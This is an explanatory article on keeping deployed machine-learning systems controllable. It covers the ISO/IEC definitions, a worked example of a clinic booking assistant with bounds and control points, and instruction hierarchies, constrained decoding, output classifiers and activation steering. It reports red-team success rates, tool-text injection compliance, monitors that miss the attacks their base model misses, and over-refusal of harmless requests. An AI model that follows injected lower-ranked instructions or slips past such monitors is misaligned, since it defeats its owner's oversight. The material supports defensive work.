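# Controllability of machine learning systems: keeping a deployed model within intended bounds

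## What controllability means and how to state the bounds

In the engineering of artificial intelligence, a system is controllable if an authorised person or an outside system can intervene in how it functions. Controllability matters most for systems built on machine learning, whose behaviour comes from statistical fitting to examples rather than from rules written by an engineer. A bank can read the rule a conventional program uses to turn down a loan, but a learned program contains no such readable rule, so whoever deploys one needs other ways to see what it is doing and to change it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued a joint technical specification on controllability in 2024. The word already had several meanings in other fields, one of which can directly conflict with what the owner of a deployed system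 wants.

### Models and the systems around them

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, software repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, but there are millions or billions of them and nobody can read them as a set of rules.

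A language model is a model whose developers trained it on text to predict what comes next in a passage. By predicting again and again it produces whole replies. Many organisations rent one from a company that runs it on its own computers, and they steer it with a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that goes in front of every conversation. The system prompt leaves the weights alone. Fine-tuning changes them: it is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, say a few thousand old conversations from a company's help desk. An agent is a model that acts through software tools, so that its output can trigger a search, a payment or a calendar entry. (The official vocabulary is looser here. In ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) an AI agent is any automated entity that senses its environment, responds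 to it and acts to achieve its goals, which arguably takes in a thermostat.)

The same vocabulary separates the model from the AI system, the engineered whole that generates outputs for objectives that humans set. A draft supplement, ISO/IEC's *Amendment 1* (2025), adds an entry for "AI model" that amounts to a model inside an AI system. *From Models to Systems*, a textbook chapter, describes a transcription service in which a speech model does the central work. The service also includes user accounts, storage, payment and monitoring, and hardly any of that involves machine learning. Controllability is a property of the whole system, because a file of weights has no off switch unless somebody builds one into the system around it.

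### The ISO/IEC definition

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines controllability as the property "which allows a controller to intervene in the functioning of the AI system". The controller can be an authorised human or another external agent, such as monitoring software. It uses "control" in the engineering sense, in which the controller monitors the output, compares it with the expected output, and corrects the system when the two differ. Someone must therefore decide what output to expect, and people often skip this step for chatbots.

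The committee sets two conditions for controllability. The system must represent its state to the controller, through internal parameters or observable characteristics, well enough for the controller to act on. It must also accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A system can meet either condition without meeting the other. If a chatbot has a working off switch but no logs, its owner can shut it down at any time but doesn't know when to. Excellent logs without a switch would let the owner see problems in detail but not shut the chatbot down.

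ISO/IEC start from the position that an AI system does not control itself. They treat a controllable AI system as two joined systems, one that performs the AI functions and one that provides the controllability, and they count the second as the external agent. Read literally, this definition excludes a model's own trained habits. For example, a language model may have learned in training to decline questions about explosives. That habit may be very valuable, but it is not control in this sense, because nobody outside the model intervenes when it operates. A supplier who is asked how they control a model therefore doesn't answer the question by saying they trained it to behave.

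A control point is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control. It can be a software function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. A span of control is the subset of control points that serve one specific purpose. The committee defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and every other state as unsafe. A note adds that uncertain states count as unsafe. This is a demanding rule, because if the logging fails for an hour, the system spent that hour in an unsafe state, however well it may have behaved. The worst unsafe state is the out-of-control state, in which the system can no longer listen for feasible instructions or execute them. The listed causes include interrupted communication, exhausted resources, security problems and "system defection", which presumably means a defect.

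It is hard for an outsider to judge how much further the specification goes. ISO/IEC sell the 34-page text for 159 Swiss francs, and the free preview ends early in clause 5, partway through a list of kinds of state. After that, only the headings in the table of contents are public. Clause 6 covers taking over and releasing control points (the steps of a handover), uncertainty during the transfer, the cost of control and "collaborative control". Clause 7 contains requirements, with a separate set for systems that keep learning in operation. It also has a heading on "controllability levels", so the committee grades controllability in some way, but the headings don't include the grades or their criteria. Clauses 8 and 9 cover design and verification and validation, and two annexes give sample documentation. If a vendor says a product meets TS 8200, the buyer should ask which requirements the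 vendor means and should probably buy the full text.

### Other uses of the word

User interface designers use "controllability" to mean the amount of control a user has. ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2023) defines "user controllability" as the degree to which a user can intervene appropriately and in time, and classes it under usability. A separate entry, "intervenability", covers an operator who steps in to prevent harm or hazard. A few pages later, the committee blurs the distinction between user and operator by explaining user controllability as something that "a human or another external agent" can exercise. CEN's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the draft second edition circulated by the European standards body, borrows "controller" and "control point" from TS 8200, but still refers to a user in the definition and a controller in the explanation. Voting on the draft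 closed in March 2026. The difference is large for anyone answerable for a deployed model, because a customer who can undo, rephrase or pick a shorter answer has user controllability, but this doesn't help the company stop the model.

The oldest technical meaning of controllability comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems through their inputs. A system is controllable in this sense if some permitted input can drive it from any starting state to any desired one. A weaker version concerns only which outputs some input can reach. A related property, observability, is whether one can work out the internal state from the outputs, and it corresponds roughly to the first of the two ISO/IEC conditions. Controllability in this sense does not depend on who supplies the input. If, for any given text, some prompt can make a language model produce it, the model is highly controllable,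 but this is a problem for its owner because a stranger can supply the prompt. The owner wants authorised inputs to reach a large set of outputs and everyone else's to reach a small one, and a single measure of reachability cannot express that.

Car makers use the word differently. In ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, controllability is the ability to avoid a specified harm through the timely reactions of the people involved, possibly with outside help. FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, gives this definition and counts passengers and bystanders among those people as well as the driver. Protean Electric's *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) explains that engineers estimate controllability for each hazardous event, along with how severe the harm would be and how often the situation arises. The consultancy Kugler Maag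 describes four classes, C0 to C3, judged by the abilities of average drivers, and notes that this requires defining an average driver. Engineers make these estimates in the concept phase, which has its own part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). ISO has since marked that part for revision.

The car engineers estimate a fact about people in a situation, so their figure cannot stand in for the ISO/IEC property. A car with no remote override may score well if any driver can brake in time. Still, their habit of asking about each event separately is worth copying. A designer can answer "If the system does this particular wrong thing, who notices, and can that person still prevent the harm?", which makes it a better question than "Is this system controllable?"

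### "Controllable AI" as a programme

Some writers treat control as a substitute for trust. In *Controllable AI*, Kieseberg, Weippl and colleagues (2023) argue that some of the requirements public bodies have listed for trustworthy AI, such as explainability, transparency, security and fairness, cannot be met in real settings, because deep learning models are too opaque and competing companies are unlikely to give up a powerful model for a weaker one they could explain. They propose assuming that no AI system deserves trust and putting methods in place to detect malfunctions and regain control, by correcting the AI component or at least removing it.

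Explainability then becomes one tool among several rather than a requirement. The paper argues against giving up ten percentage points of accuracy in a cancer detector to get an explanation, and notes that human drivers often cannot explain their mistakes either. It suggests detecting a loss of control with sanity checks, which are simple boundaries whose violation is easy to see even when the model's reasoning is not. A trivial example of a violation is a diagnosis of testicular cancer in a biological woman; a less trivial one is telephone traffic that does not fit the day of the week. When nobody can write such boundaries by hand, a second model trained on different but overlapping data can supply them. The paper's methods for regaining control include hard rules that overrule the model's decision, training against explicitly stated "non-goals", and fail-safes that reset the system when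 certain internal events occur. For military uses, it adds "destructive backdoors" that shut the system down permanently.

This is a sensible starting point for someone who rents a model, since they cannot inspect the weights and would gain little from a promise of trustworthiness. Kieseberg and colleagues are also right that these systems are "data defined software": the code can stay the same while a new model changes everything about the behaviour, as can happen to a customer whose supplier updates the model overnight. But their paper is an editorial with no experiments, and they call for these as well as case studies and standard ways of certifying controllability. Their claim about what companies will do is an untested prediction. They concede that some of the tools also create risks, since an attacker could find a backdoor built for the owner. They relax transparency as a requirement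 because human decision-makers cannot meet it, but then call transparent decisions a prerequisite for detecting and managing loss of control. These positions are consistent only if the second kind of transparency means a record of which component decided what, and when, without an account of why. That reading is plausible, and such a record is modest enough to build. Whether control without understanding can work at all is a separate dispute, which depends on what users do with the controls they get.

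Sanity checks depend, too, on somebody knowing the boundary. The testicular-cancer rule works because every doctor agrees on it in advance.

### Accuracy, good values and oversight

A system can be controllable and still often be wrong. ISO/IEC lists correctness separately in its quality model, defines it as the degree to which a system gives the right results with the precision needed, and notes that machine learning systems do not usually achieve it in all circumstances. Improving accuracy does not make a system controllable. *From Models to Systems* borrows an example from the engineer Geoff Hulten, a toaster that uses a learned model to choose the toasting time. More training data will make burnt toast rarer, but no amount of it rules out an absurd prediction that sets fire to the kitchen. To rule out the fire, the toaster needs ordinary code that caps the time, a temperature sensor that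 cuts in above a threshold, or a cheap thermal fuse that interrupts the power, none of which improves the toast.

Controllability is also distinct from good values. Training may leave a model disposed to be honest and careful, but controllability is the ability of someone outside the model to direct or limit what it does. ISO/IEC state that they do not presuppose who or what does the controlling, so a swindler's chatbot that obeys the swindler's every instruction is as controllable as an equally obedient hospital chatbot. Even a model with good values needs outside control, because its owner has no reliable way to confirm that it has them and would find out about an exception only when it happened.

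Human oversight is the concept closest to controllability and the one most often confused with it. ISO/IEC call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight", because a person assigned to oversee a system with no control points can only watch it. A controllable system can still lack human oversight, since the controller may be software or the person in charge may not be paying attention. *From Models to Systems* points out that people are generally bad at monitoring automated systems and may be unable to check a model's predictions even if they try.

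### Writing bounds for a clinic's assistant

Bounds are the written, checkable limits on what a deployed system may say or do. An invented case shows why they need to be checkable. A clinic has two doctors, a practice manager, and a receptionist who works from eight until six. An assistant built on a rented language model chats with patients on the clinic's website at all hours and books their appointments. A small IT firm has connected the assistant to the clinic's calendar, which makes it an agent. The manager has written down its purpose in one sentence: the assistant books appointments and must not advise on doses.

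The booking half is nearly checkable as it stands. "Advise on doses" is not. A patient asks whether she may take two tablets instead of one before her visit. "Two should be fine" is plainly advice. What about "the leaflet gives one", or "please follow your prescription"? Sensible people on the staff would disagree, and two reviewers who disagree about what a breach is cannot count breaches. One of the doctors has to decide, in writing, and the result might look like this:

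1. No reply contains an amount, a frequency or a time of taking for any medicine, even if the patient typed it first.
2. No reply tells a patient to start, stop, skip or change a medicine, or judges whether an amount is right.
3. When a message mentions both a medicine and a quantity, the assistant sends a fixed text that a doctor has written, with the clinic's number and the emergency number, and passes the conversation to a person.
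4. The assistant creates, moves and cancels appointments only in free slots within the next 90 days, and only for the patient whose identity the website has confirmed.
5. It does not open medical records, and it does not write free text into the calendar.
6. The limits hold in every language a patient may use.

The first bound is stricter than it needs to be, since repeating a patient's own figure back to her is usually harmless. The clinic accepts some stilted replies because a simple program can look for a number next to the name of a medicine, whereas deciding whether the number amounts to advice takes judgement. The third bound is there because a list of prohibitions would allow the assistant to answer someone who has just swallowed twelve tablets with a polite refusal and the offer of a routine appointment. The fifth bans free text because the assistant could otherwise put a dose in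 an appointment note, which the clinic's software then emails to the patient as a reminder.

These bounds differ in how firmly anyone can enforce them. Ordinary code in the calendar can enforce the fourth exactly, as the cap on the toaster does, by rejecting any entry that falls outside the free slots or belongs to another patient. Advice written in prose can't be checked this exactly, because a reply can judge a dose without giving a number ("that sounds like plenty"). The clinic can only estimate how often this happens, so the bound needs to state how breaches will be measured. Suppose a doctor reads 500 randomly chosen conversations a month and finds no breach. If the true share of breaching conversations were p, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. A clean sample is therefore consistent with a true rate of up to roughly 0.6%, or about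 twelve conversations a month in a clinic that has 2,000. The doctors should decide whether twelve is tolerable before they see the results.

The car engineers' question helps decide where to be strict. If the assistant books the wrong slot, the receptionist notices in the morning and calls the patient. If it endorses a double dose at eleven at night, only the patient can avert the harm, and she asked because she did not know. The dosing risk justifies awkward replies and false alarms that would be absurd for bookings.

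ISO/IEC recommend that each state be meaningful to the business, last long enough for someone to test it and act on it, be observable to qualified people, and have a defined way to enter it. A language model's reply normally goes straight to the patient's screen, which leaves no time for a check. To meet the duration requirement, the clinic has to hold each reply as a draft until the check has run.

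| State | How staff recognise it | Class | Way in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | Log shows replies and entries within the bounds | Safe | Manager switches the assistant on |
| Draft held | A reply is waiting for its check | Safe | Every reply passes through it |
| With the receptionist | Her name stands on the conversation | Safe | Her handover button, or bound 3 |
| Talk only | Replies continue, calendar access is gone | Safe while bounds 1 to 3 hold | IT firm withdraws the calendar key |
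| Off | Website shows only the telephone numbers | Safe | Off switch |
| Breach | Log holds a reply or entry outside the bounds | Unsafe | In tests, a planted bad reply |
| Unknown | Log has stopped, or the supplier has changed the model since the last test | Unsafe | In tests, unplugging the log |
| Out of control | Someone has pressed the off switch and replies keep coming | Unsafe | In tests, a simulated dead connection |

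Most clinics would leave out the "Unknown" row. Under the rule on uncertain states, an overnight update by the supplier puts the assistant in an unsafe state as soon as it takes effect, even before any bad reply, and the assistant stays in that state until someone has tested the new version. Until then, the clinic has no grounds to assume that the new model behaves like the old one, so the rule is justified even though it seems harsh for a booking assistant.

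| Control point | Who holds it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Supplier | Everything the model has learned |
| Model version | Supplier; the clinic can keep an old version only as long as the contract allows | Which model answers |
| System prompt | Practice manager | Standing instructions |
| Reply check | IT firm runs it, a doctor owns the list of medicines | Which drafts reach patients |
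| Calendar key | IT firm | Whether the assistant can book at all |
| Handover button | Receptionist | Who is answering |
| Off switch | Practice manager and receptionist | Whether the assistant runs |

The span of control depends on the purpose. The clinic and its IT firm can use the system prompt, the reply check, the handover button and the off switch to stop dose advice, but only the calendar key and the off switch to protect the calendar. Neither can change the model's weights, so if the model persistently tends to give advice about tablets, they can only work around that tendency.

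The table deliberately omits the patients' message box. A patient is not an authorised controller, so in ISO/IEC terms nothing she types is a control. However, her messages and the manager's system prompt reach the model as parts of one long text, and the model has only learned habits for telling which to obey. The table records who is authorised to control the model, but only those habits enforce it.

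Writing down the holders also reveals a gap in the rota. From six in the evening until eight in the morning, the assistant is still running but nobody is on duty to use the off switch. Bound 3 is impossible to meet during those hours, because the handover button leads to an empty desk. The manager can take the switch home, pay an answering service, or set a timer to turn the assistant off at six. A timer counts as a controller under the definition, but it will shut out patients who only want to book at nine in the evening, and they were probably the reason for having an assistant.

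## Limiting what a model says

The first three of the clinic's bounds concern what the model says, so the calendar code that enforces the fourth can't enforce them. An owner can limit what a model says at four points: the instructions the model reads, the choice of each next word, a check on the finished reply, and the numbers the model computes while producing that reply. The clinic can write instructions and check replies with almost any supplier. It can restrict the choice of words if the supplier allows it, but it can act on the computed numbers only by running a model itself.

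### Ranked instructions

Developers mark each part of the text with its source so that a model can tell the manager's system prompt from the patient's question, and they train the model to give some sources priority over others. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. The system message carries the supplier's safety rules, the developer message comes from whoever builds a product on the model, the user message comes from the person typing, and a tool message contains what a search or another program returned. The clinic's "system prompt" is a developer message in this scheme, so it ranks above the patients' messages and below the supplier's. OpenAI gives the example of a maths tutor whose developer has told it not to give answers away. If a pupil begs for the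 solution of x² + 2x + 1 = 0, the model should help factor the equation without revealing that x = −1.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, write the rule as a set of permitted replies that shrinks rank by rank. Let B₀ contain every possible reply, and let Cᵢ contain the replies that would satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting from the top. Then:

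Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if the two sets overlap, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

Suppose the clinic has barred the model from giving doses. If a patient asks for a reply in Spanish, the set of allowed replies narrows to Spanish replies that contain no dose. If she asks for a dose, no allowed reply can satisfy her, so the model disregards the request. If she asks for both in one message, the formula, read literally, discards both requests. Under the accompanying text, the model more sensibly disregards only the request for a dose. The formula describes the aim of the training. No program computes these sets while the model is answering, so the ranking guarantees nothing about any single reply, and the only way to learn how well it holds is to count how often replies follow it.

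The first careful measurements found that models usually failed to put the system message ahead of a conflicting user message. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of contradictory constraints, such as at least ten sentences against fewer than five. Each constraint was tested in the higher-ranked position, giving 1,200 test items, and code could check every answer. The six models, all from 2024, followed a single constraint 74.8 to 90.8% of the time. When the system and user messages held opposite constraints, the models followed the system message in only 9.6 to 45.8% of conflicts on average, depending on the model. Larger models were not always better, as GPT-4o did slightly worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Some failures satisfied neither constraint, and some reflected existing preferences, since all six models tended to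 use lowercase letters whichever message asked for capitals. Numbering the constraints and stating which one takes precedence raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate from 20.3 to 76.8%, and putting that statement in the system message or the user message made little difference.

Suppliers have since trained models directly to follow the ranking. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software grades a model's attempts and adjusts its weights to favour those that score well. Each training task paired a very simple high-ranking instruction, such as to answer only yes or no, with a conflicting lower-ranking message that a second model wrote to be as tempting as possible. A short script graded the reply. On a separate set of longer conversations, GPT-5-Mini's score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 in conflicts between system and user, and from 0.83 to 0.95 in conflicts between developer and user,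 as in the clinic's case. It stayed at 0.86 in conflicts between system and developer. Comparing 0.95 with the earlier 45.8% does not give a rate of progress, because the two tests used different models, conflicts and graders.

The training made the model worse for people who chat with it. The share of comparisons it won against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. A model can score well on conflicts by refusing whenever a message looks suspicious, so the training set included harmless requests that were made to look forbidden, and refusing them counted as wrong. When Guo and colleagues left those tasks out, helpfulness on their safety tests dropped from 0.77 to 0.61.

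For newer models, the widest independent comparison comes from McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, who work at HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems. They ran 32 configurations through 2,323 conflicts. On average the models kept to the system message in 84.6% of conflicts with the user, and to the user's task in 69.6% of conflicts with text that a tool had returned. The spread matters more than the averages:

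| Model | System over user | User over tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

A clinic that picked Grok 4.20 for its website chat based on the first column would find it less reliable than that column suggests once the assistant could read incoming email. Compliance also depends on the kind of rule. Models did best at staying on permitted topics (97.1%), and a ban on dose advice is probably closest to that. These are rates per conflict, so if 40 patients a month press the assistant about a dose, 97.1% still means about one improper reply a month.

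McCauley and colleagues also varied how firmly the system message stated its rule. Models followed a bare statement of the rule in 78.3% of direct conflicts. Adding clauses that told the model to disregard attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal, and the score fell to 85.0%, with DeepSeek V3.1 dropping from 88.6% to 41.1%. This version was harder to pass because a reply had to both respect the rule and produce the scripted words, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often. The clinic's third bound also requires scripted words, in this case a fixed text from a doctor. The clinic should have ordinary code send that text, since requiring a model to recite it adds a second way to fail. Wording made a difference of fifteen points in these tests, and a practice manager who writes such a prompt has no training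 in it.

Suppliers now report much better figures than these. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 99.99% on the company's instruction-hierarchy tests, or one failure in 10,000 attempts. OpenAI designed the tests and trained the model against the same kind of automated attacker that they use. The figure is evidence that training can nearly eliminate the failures it targets. It is less clear how far this carries over to other kinds of conflict, and an earlier model's results are a reason for caution. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, tagged instructions with up to twelve levels of priority, as might happen when a supplier, a head office, a branch, an IT firm and several programs all contribute rules. No model passed half of the 853 tasks. According to *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro came first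 with 42.7% and GPT-5.4 reached 39.5%, although GPT-5.4's reported scores on ordinary tests with two levels are above 99%.

The scoring accounts for part of that collapse. A model passed a task only if it met every instruction in force, and tasks in one half of the test averaged 12.8 such instructions. A model that met each one 93% of the time, independently, would pass about 40% of those tasks. But scores also fell when tasks had more priority levels and the same number of instructions to satisfy, so the ranking itself was part of the difficulty. Rewriting the priority tags in another notation lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by more than eight points. Deployers therefore have reason to limit the number of sources that can give a model instructions.

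Models that anyone can download may not give the system message special priority. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) kept the text of each instruction fixed and changed only how it reached the model, over nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 such models. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, Alibaba's Qwen models usually followed the later lines. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy, in the replies where they acted at all. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model tested followed the same policy less often as a genuine system message than as a labelled line in a user message, by 6 to 49 points. These conflicts were about office file names and formats, and the gap may differ for medical questions. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that followed one side mentioned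 the conflict, so the clinic would need to check for these failures itself, whatever the subject, because replies rarely reveal them.

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and separate software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter between these two operations. The filter sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call that sum the feasible mass, α. The filter thus changes a permitted token's probability from π to π/α.

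Suppose the clinic's software uses the model to judge whether a patient's message concerns a medicine, and the model's probabilities are 0.30 for "yes", 0.10 for "no" and 0.60 for "maybe". The programmer wants a clean answer and permits only "yes" and "no". These two answers have a total probability of 0.40, so "yes" becomes 0.30/0.40 = 0.75 and "no" becomes 0.25. The log then shows a fairly confident "yes", with no record that the model's most probable answer was "maybe".

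There are two easy remedies. The programmer can add "maybe" to the permitted answers and send those conversations to the receptionist. Or the software can record α at every step, because a low value shows that the model was likely to produce something the filter didn't allow. Recording α requires access to the model's probabilities, which a supplier may not give.

The guarantee is unusually strong. Every finished output fits the permitted pattern, for any patient and any question, because the model cannot select a forbidden token. This makes the method the natural way to connect a model to other software, which may fail if a single bracket is missing. The guarantee covers only the form of the output, so the content can still be wrong. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a model that had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and put the answer straight into a fixed template. It followed the template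 perfectly but gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

Researchers disagree about whether the filter causes such errors. Reddy and colleagues argue that it does, because a model that would otherwise begin "The answer is" must begin with a bracket and a field name, both of which it assigns low probability. By the time it reaches the blank, it is continuing a text unlike anything it would have written without the filter. They let the model draft an answer freely, then fill in the template with the draft in view. Average accuracy over six models and four sets of problems rose from 32.9% to 43.5%, but the method requires generating two texts instead of one.

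Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Constrained Decoding* that filtered output did worse in earlier studies mostly because those studies also changed the prompt and the expected format when they switched on the filter. With both held fixed, filtered output matched or beat free output in open models of up to 32 billion weights. They also offer a proof that the filter can't make the right answer less probable, assuming that the model's reasoning before the answer stays the same and that the right answer is among the permitted ones. If the right answer has probability P without the filter, then with the filter it has P divided by the product of the feasible masses, which are the total probabilities of the permitted tokens at each step. Each mass is at most one, so the division can't make P smaller.

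The two groups disagree less than it seems. Nguyen and colleagues accept that models can reason worse inside a template than in free prose, and both papers support letting the model reason first and filtering only the final answer. The proof's second assumption fails in the clinic's example. If the message was unclear, the filter has cut the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to zero.

A toy case in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) shows another problem that the proof does not rule out. A model generates strings of five binary digits, all 32 equally likely. The rule is that a string starting with 0 must continue with zeros, which leaves 17 valid strings: 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. A fair selection would give each a probability of 1/17. But the filter works one digit at a time. The first digit is 0 half the time, and only zeros can follow it, so 00000 comes up with probability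 1/2. The other sixteen stay at 1/32 each. Although no valid string is less likely than it was without the filter, as the proof requires, 00000 has gained all the probability of the fifteen forbidden strings. If 00000 is a wrong answer, the filter has turned a rare mistake into the most common output.

For the clinic, the best use of constrained decoding is to stop the model from writing to patients at all. The model could choose one of five codes (book, move, cancel, answer a question about opening hours, hand over) and an appointment from the list of free slots, and the website would then show a sentence staff wrote in advance. No reply could contain a dose, because none of the prepared sentences contains one. Patients with complicated requests would get clumsy answers, which removes much of the reason for using a language model. The remaining danger is that the model could choose the wrong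 code, for example by filing a message about twelve swallowed tablets under "book". Filtering free text is a poorer option because a rule such as a ban on digits would block every appointment time as well as most doses.

### Output classifiers

An output classifier is a separate program that checks a finished draft and either releases or blocks it. The clinic's reply check, one of the simplest kind, searches for a number near the name of a medicine. Others use a small model trained on labelled examples, or a second large model given written instructions. Most produce a score, and the owner sets the threshold above which the program blocks a draft. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless replies. Unlike the ranking, the check runs outside the model, so it counts as control in the ISO/IEC sense. It also works with a rented model whose weights the clinic cannot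 see.

It makes two kinds of error, and the rarer the violations, the more the second kind dominates. Suppose the assistant writes 10,000 replies, of which 10 contain dose advice. The classifier catches 90% of violations and raises a false alarm on 1% of good replies, which sounds excellent. It catches nine of the ten. It also blocks 1% of the 9,990 good replies, or about 100. Of roughly 109 blocked replies, nine deserved it, so only about 8% of the blocks are right. In general, with a violation rate p, a catch rate r and a false-alarm rate f, the share of correct blocks is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). The same classifier looks very different on other mixtures:

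| Violations in 10,000 replies | Caught | Good replies blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |

The bottom row resembles a typical test set, half good and half bad, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the 99%. For half of the blocks in the clinic to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

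Whether a precision of 8% is acceptable depends on what happens when a reply is blocked. If 10,000 replies are a month's traffic, about three patients a day get the doctor's fixed text and a phone number when they only wanted to know whether a particular doctor could discuss their metformin at 10:30. The clinic can tolerate that, but not a rule that wakes a doctor for each block, because after two weeks of false alarms the doctor would stop responding. The tenth violation is a harder problem because it is among the roughly 9,890 replies that passed, and a doctor who reads 500 of those at random has a one-in-twenty chance of seeing it.

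Published error rates are often hard to apply to a setting like this. Guo and colleagues tested a monitor, a second copy of the model that read each conversation and judged whether the reply respected the ranking. They paid 127 people to try to make the model break its instructions, usually with $510 in bounties for each pairing of a system and a type of task. The testers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% after the training, and 7.1% with both the training and the monitor. The last two rates are about 31 of 265 tasks and 19 of 268, and chance alone could produce a gap that large about one time in fourteen.

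At face value, the monitor stopped about four in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. A monitor with a 90% catch rate would cut the success rate from 11.7% to 1.2% only if its failures were independent of the model's, and a monitor built from the same model is likely to miss the same cases. The test also didn't penalise false alarms, since it counted every flagged reply as a successful defence. On fixed test sets, where Guo and colleagues did measure general ability, adding safeguards of this sort to the trained model improved robustness slightly but reduced ability by more, and some safeguards lowered both.

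A second large model can judge responses very accurately when someone has written down exactly what it should look for. McCauley and colleagues used one, with detailed four-step scoring guides, to mark the parts of their test that code couldn't, and its pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with human labels on all 300 responses they checked. By the same arithmetic as for the clinic's 500 conversations, finding no errors in 300 responses is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1%. The upper limit for the false-alarm rate is higher, because only some of the 300 were good replies. The check therefore doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%, which in the worked example made about 92% of the blocks wrong.

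Running the checker delays each reply, adds a second bill if the checker is a large model, and requires someone to read what it blocked. That reading is worth the time because it is the only easy way to measure the false-alarm rate on the clinic's own patients.

### Activation steering

The fourth mechanism changes the model's computation while it runs. A language model processes text in layers, and after each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token, called its activations or internal state. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to that state. Engineers commonly find the vector by running the model on examples that show some trait and examples that lack it, then subtracting the average state of the second group from that of the first. If h is the state at some layer and v is the vector, the model continues with h + cv, where the number c sets the strength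 and a negative c pushes away from the trait. For the clinic, v might come from replies that discuss doses and replies that decline to.

The method applies the same push to every token of every reply, including replies about opening hours. A small c changes little, while a large c moves the state far from anything seen in training and can degrade the text. At any strength, the push only makes a dose less likely to appear, whereas a filter makes it impossible. An instruction in a prompt can also have side effects on the rest of the reply, but the manager can at least read the instruction.

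*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a related but narrower method, V-Steer, which rescales a model's existing vectors instead of adding a new one. When a model computes its next token, parts of it called attention heads each form a weighted sum of vectors, one for every earlier token. V-Steer first processes the whole prompt and identifies the heads that draw more on the user's instruction than on the system message it conflicts with. In those heads, it enlarges the vectors for the system message and shrinks those for the conflicting text. The model keeps these vectors in memory while it writes, so one edit at the start lasts for the whole reply and barely slows it. Methods that adjust the weights of the sum can make generation up to 2.4 times slower.

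Zeng and colleagues used the conflicts from *Control Illusion*, so their results line up with the earlier ones by Geng and colleagues. The figures are the share of replies that followed the system message's constraint and not the user's, on the simple version of the prompts:

| Model | System message alone | With "You must always follow this" | With numbered constraints and a stated priority | V-Steer |
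|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 10.8% | 37.2% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 10.1% | 11.8% | 38.7% | 74.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.2% | 31.7% | 75.8% | 83.2% |

In another arrangement of the same prompts, the largest model went from 4.9 to 92.0%. These effects are large, and for the two small models nothing in the prompt came close. For the 70B model, however, plain labels achieved most of the gain, and anyone can type a label. Even at the best figure, the model resolved about one conflict in twelve wrongly, in a test where code could check every answer and the two conflicting sentences were known in advance. In a patient's message, the conflicting sentences are not marked, and the clinic cannot simply refuse everything she types, because that would include her request for an appointment.

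V-Steer can boost instructions other than those in the system message. When Zeng and colleagues used it to boost an intern's demand over a conflicting one from a chief executive, the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the chief executive fell from 42.1% to 14.9%. Anyone with access to the V-Steer setting can choose which instructions to boost, so the setting needs the same protection against unauthorised changes as the system prompt.

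Steering a model's activations requires access to its weights and the machine they run on, and a customer who rents a model has neither. The clinic would have to leave its supplier and run a downloadable model, which would probably follow the system message less reliably before any steering. In the comparison by McCauley and colleagues, downloadable models followed the system message in an average of 78.6% of cases where it conflicted with the user, compared with 88.7% for closed models.

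## Limiting what a model does

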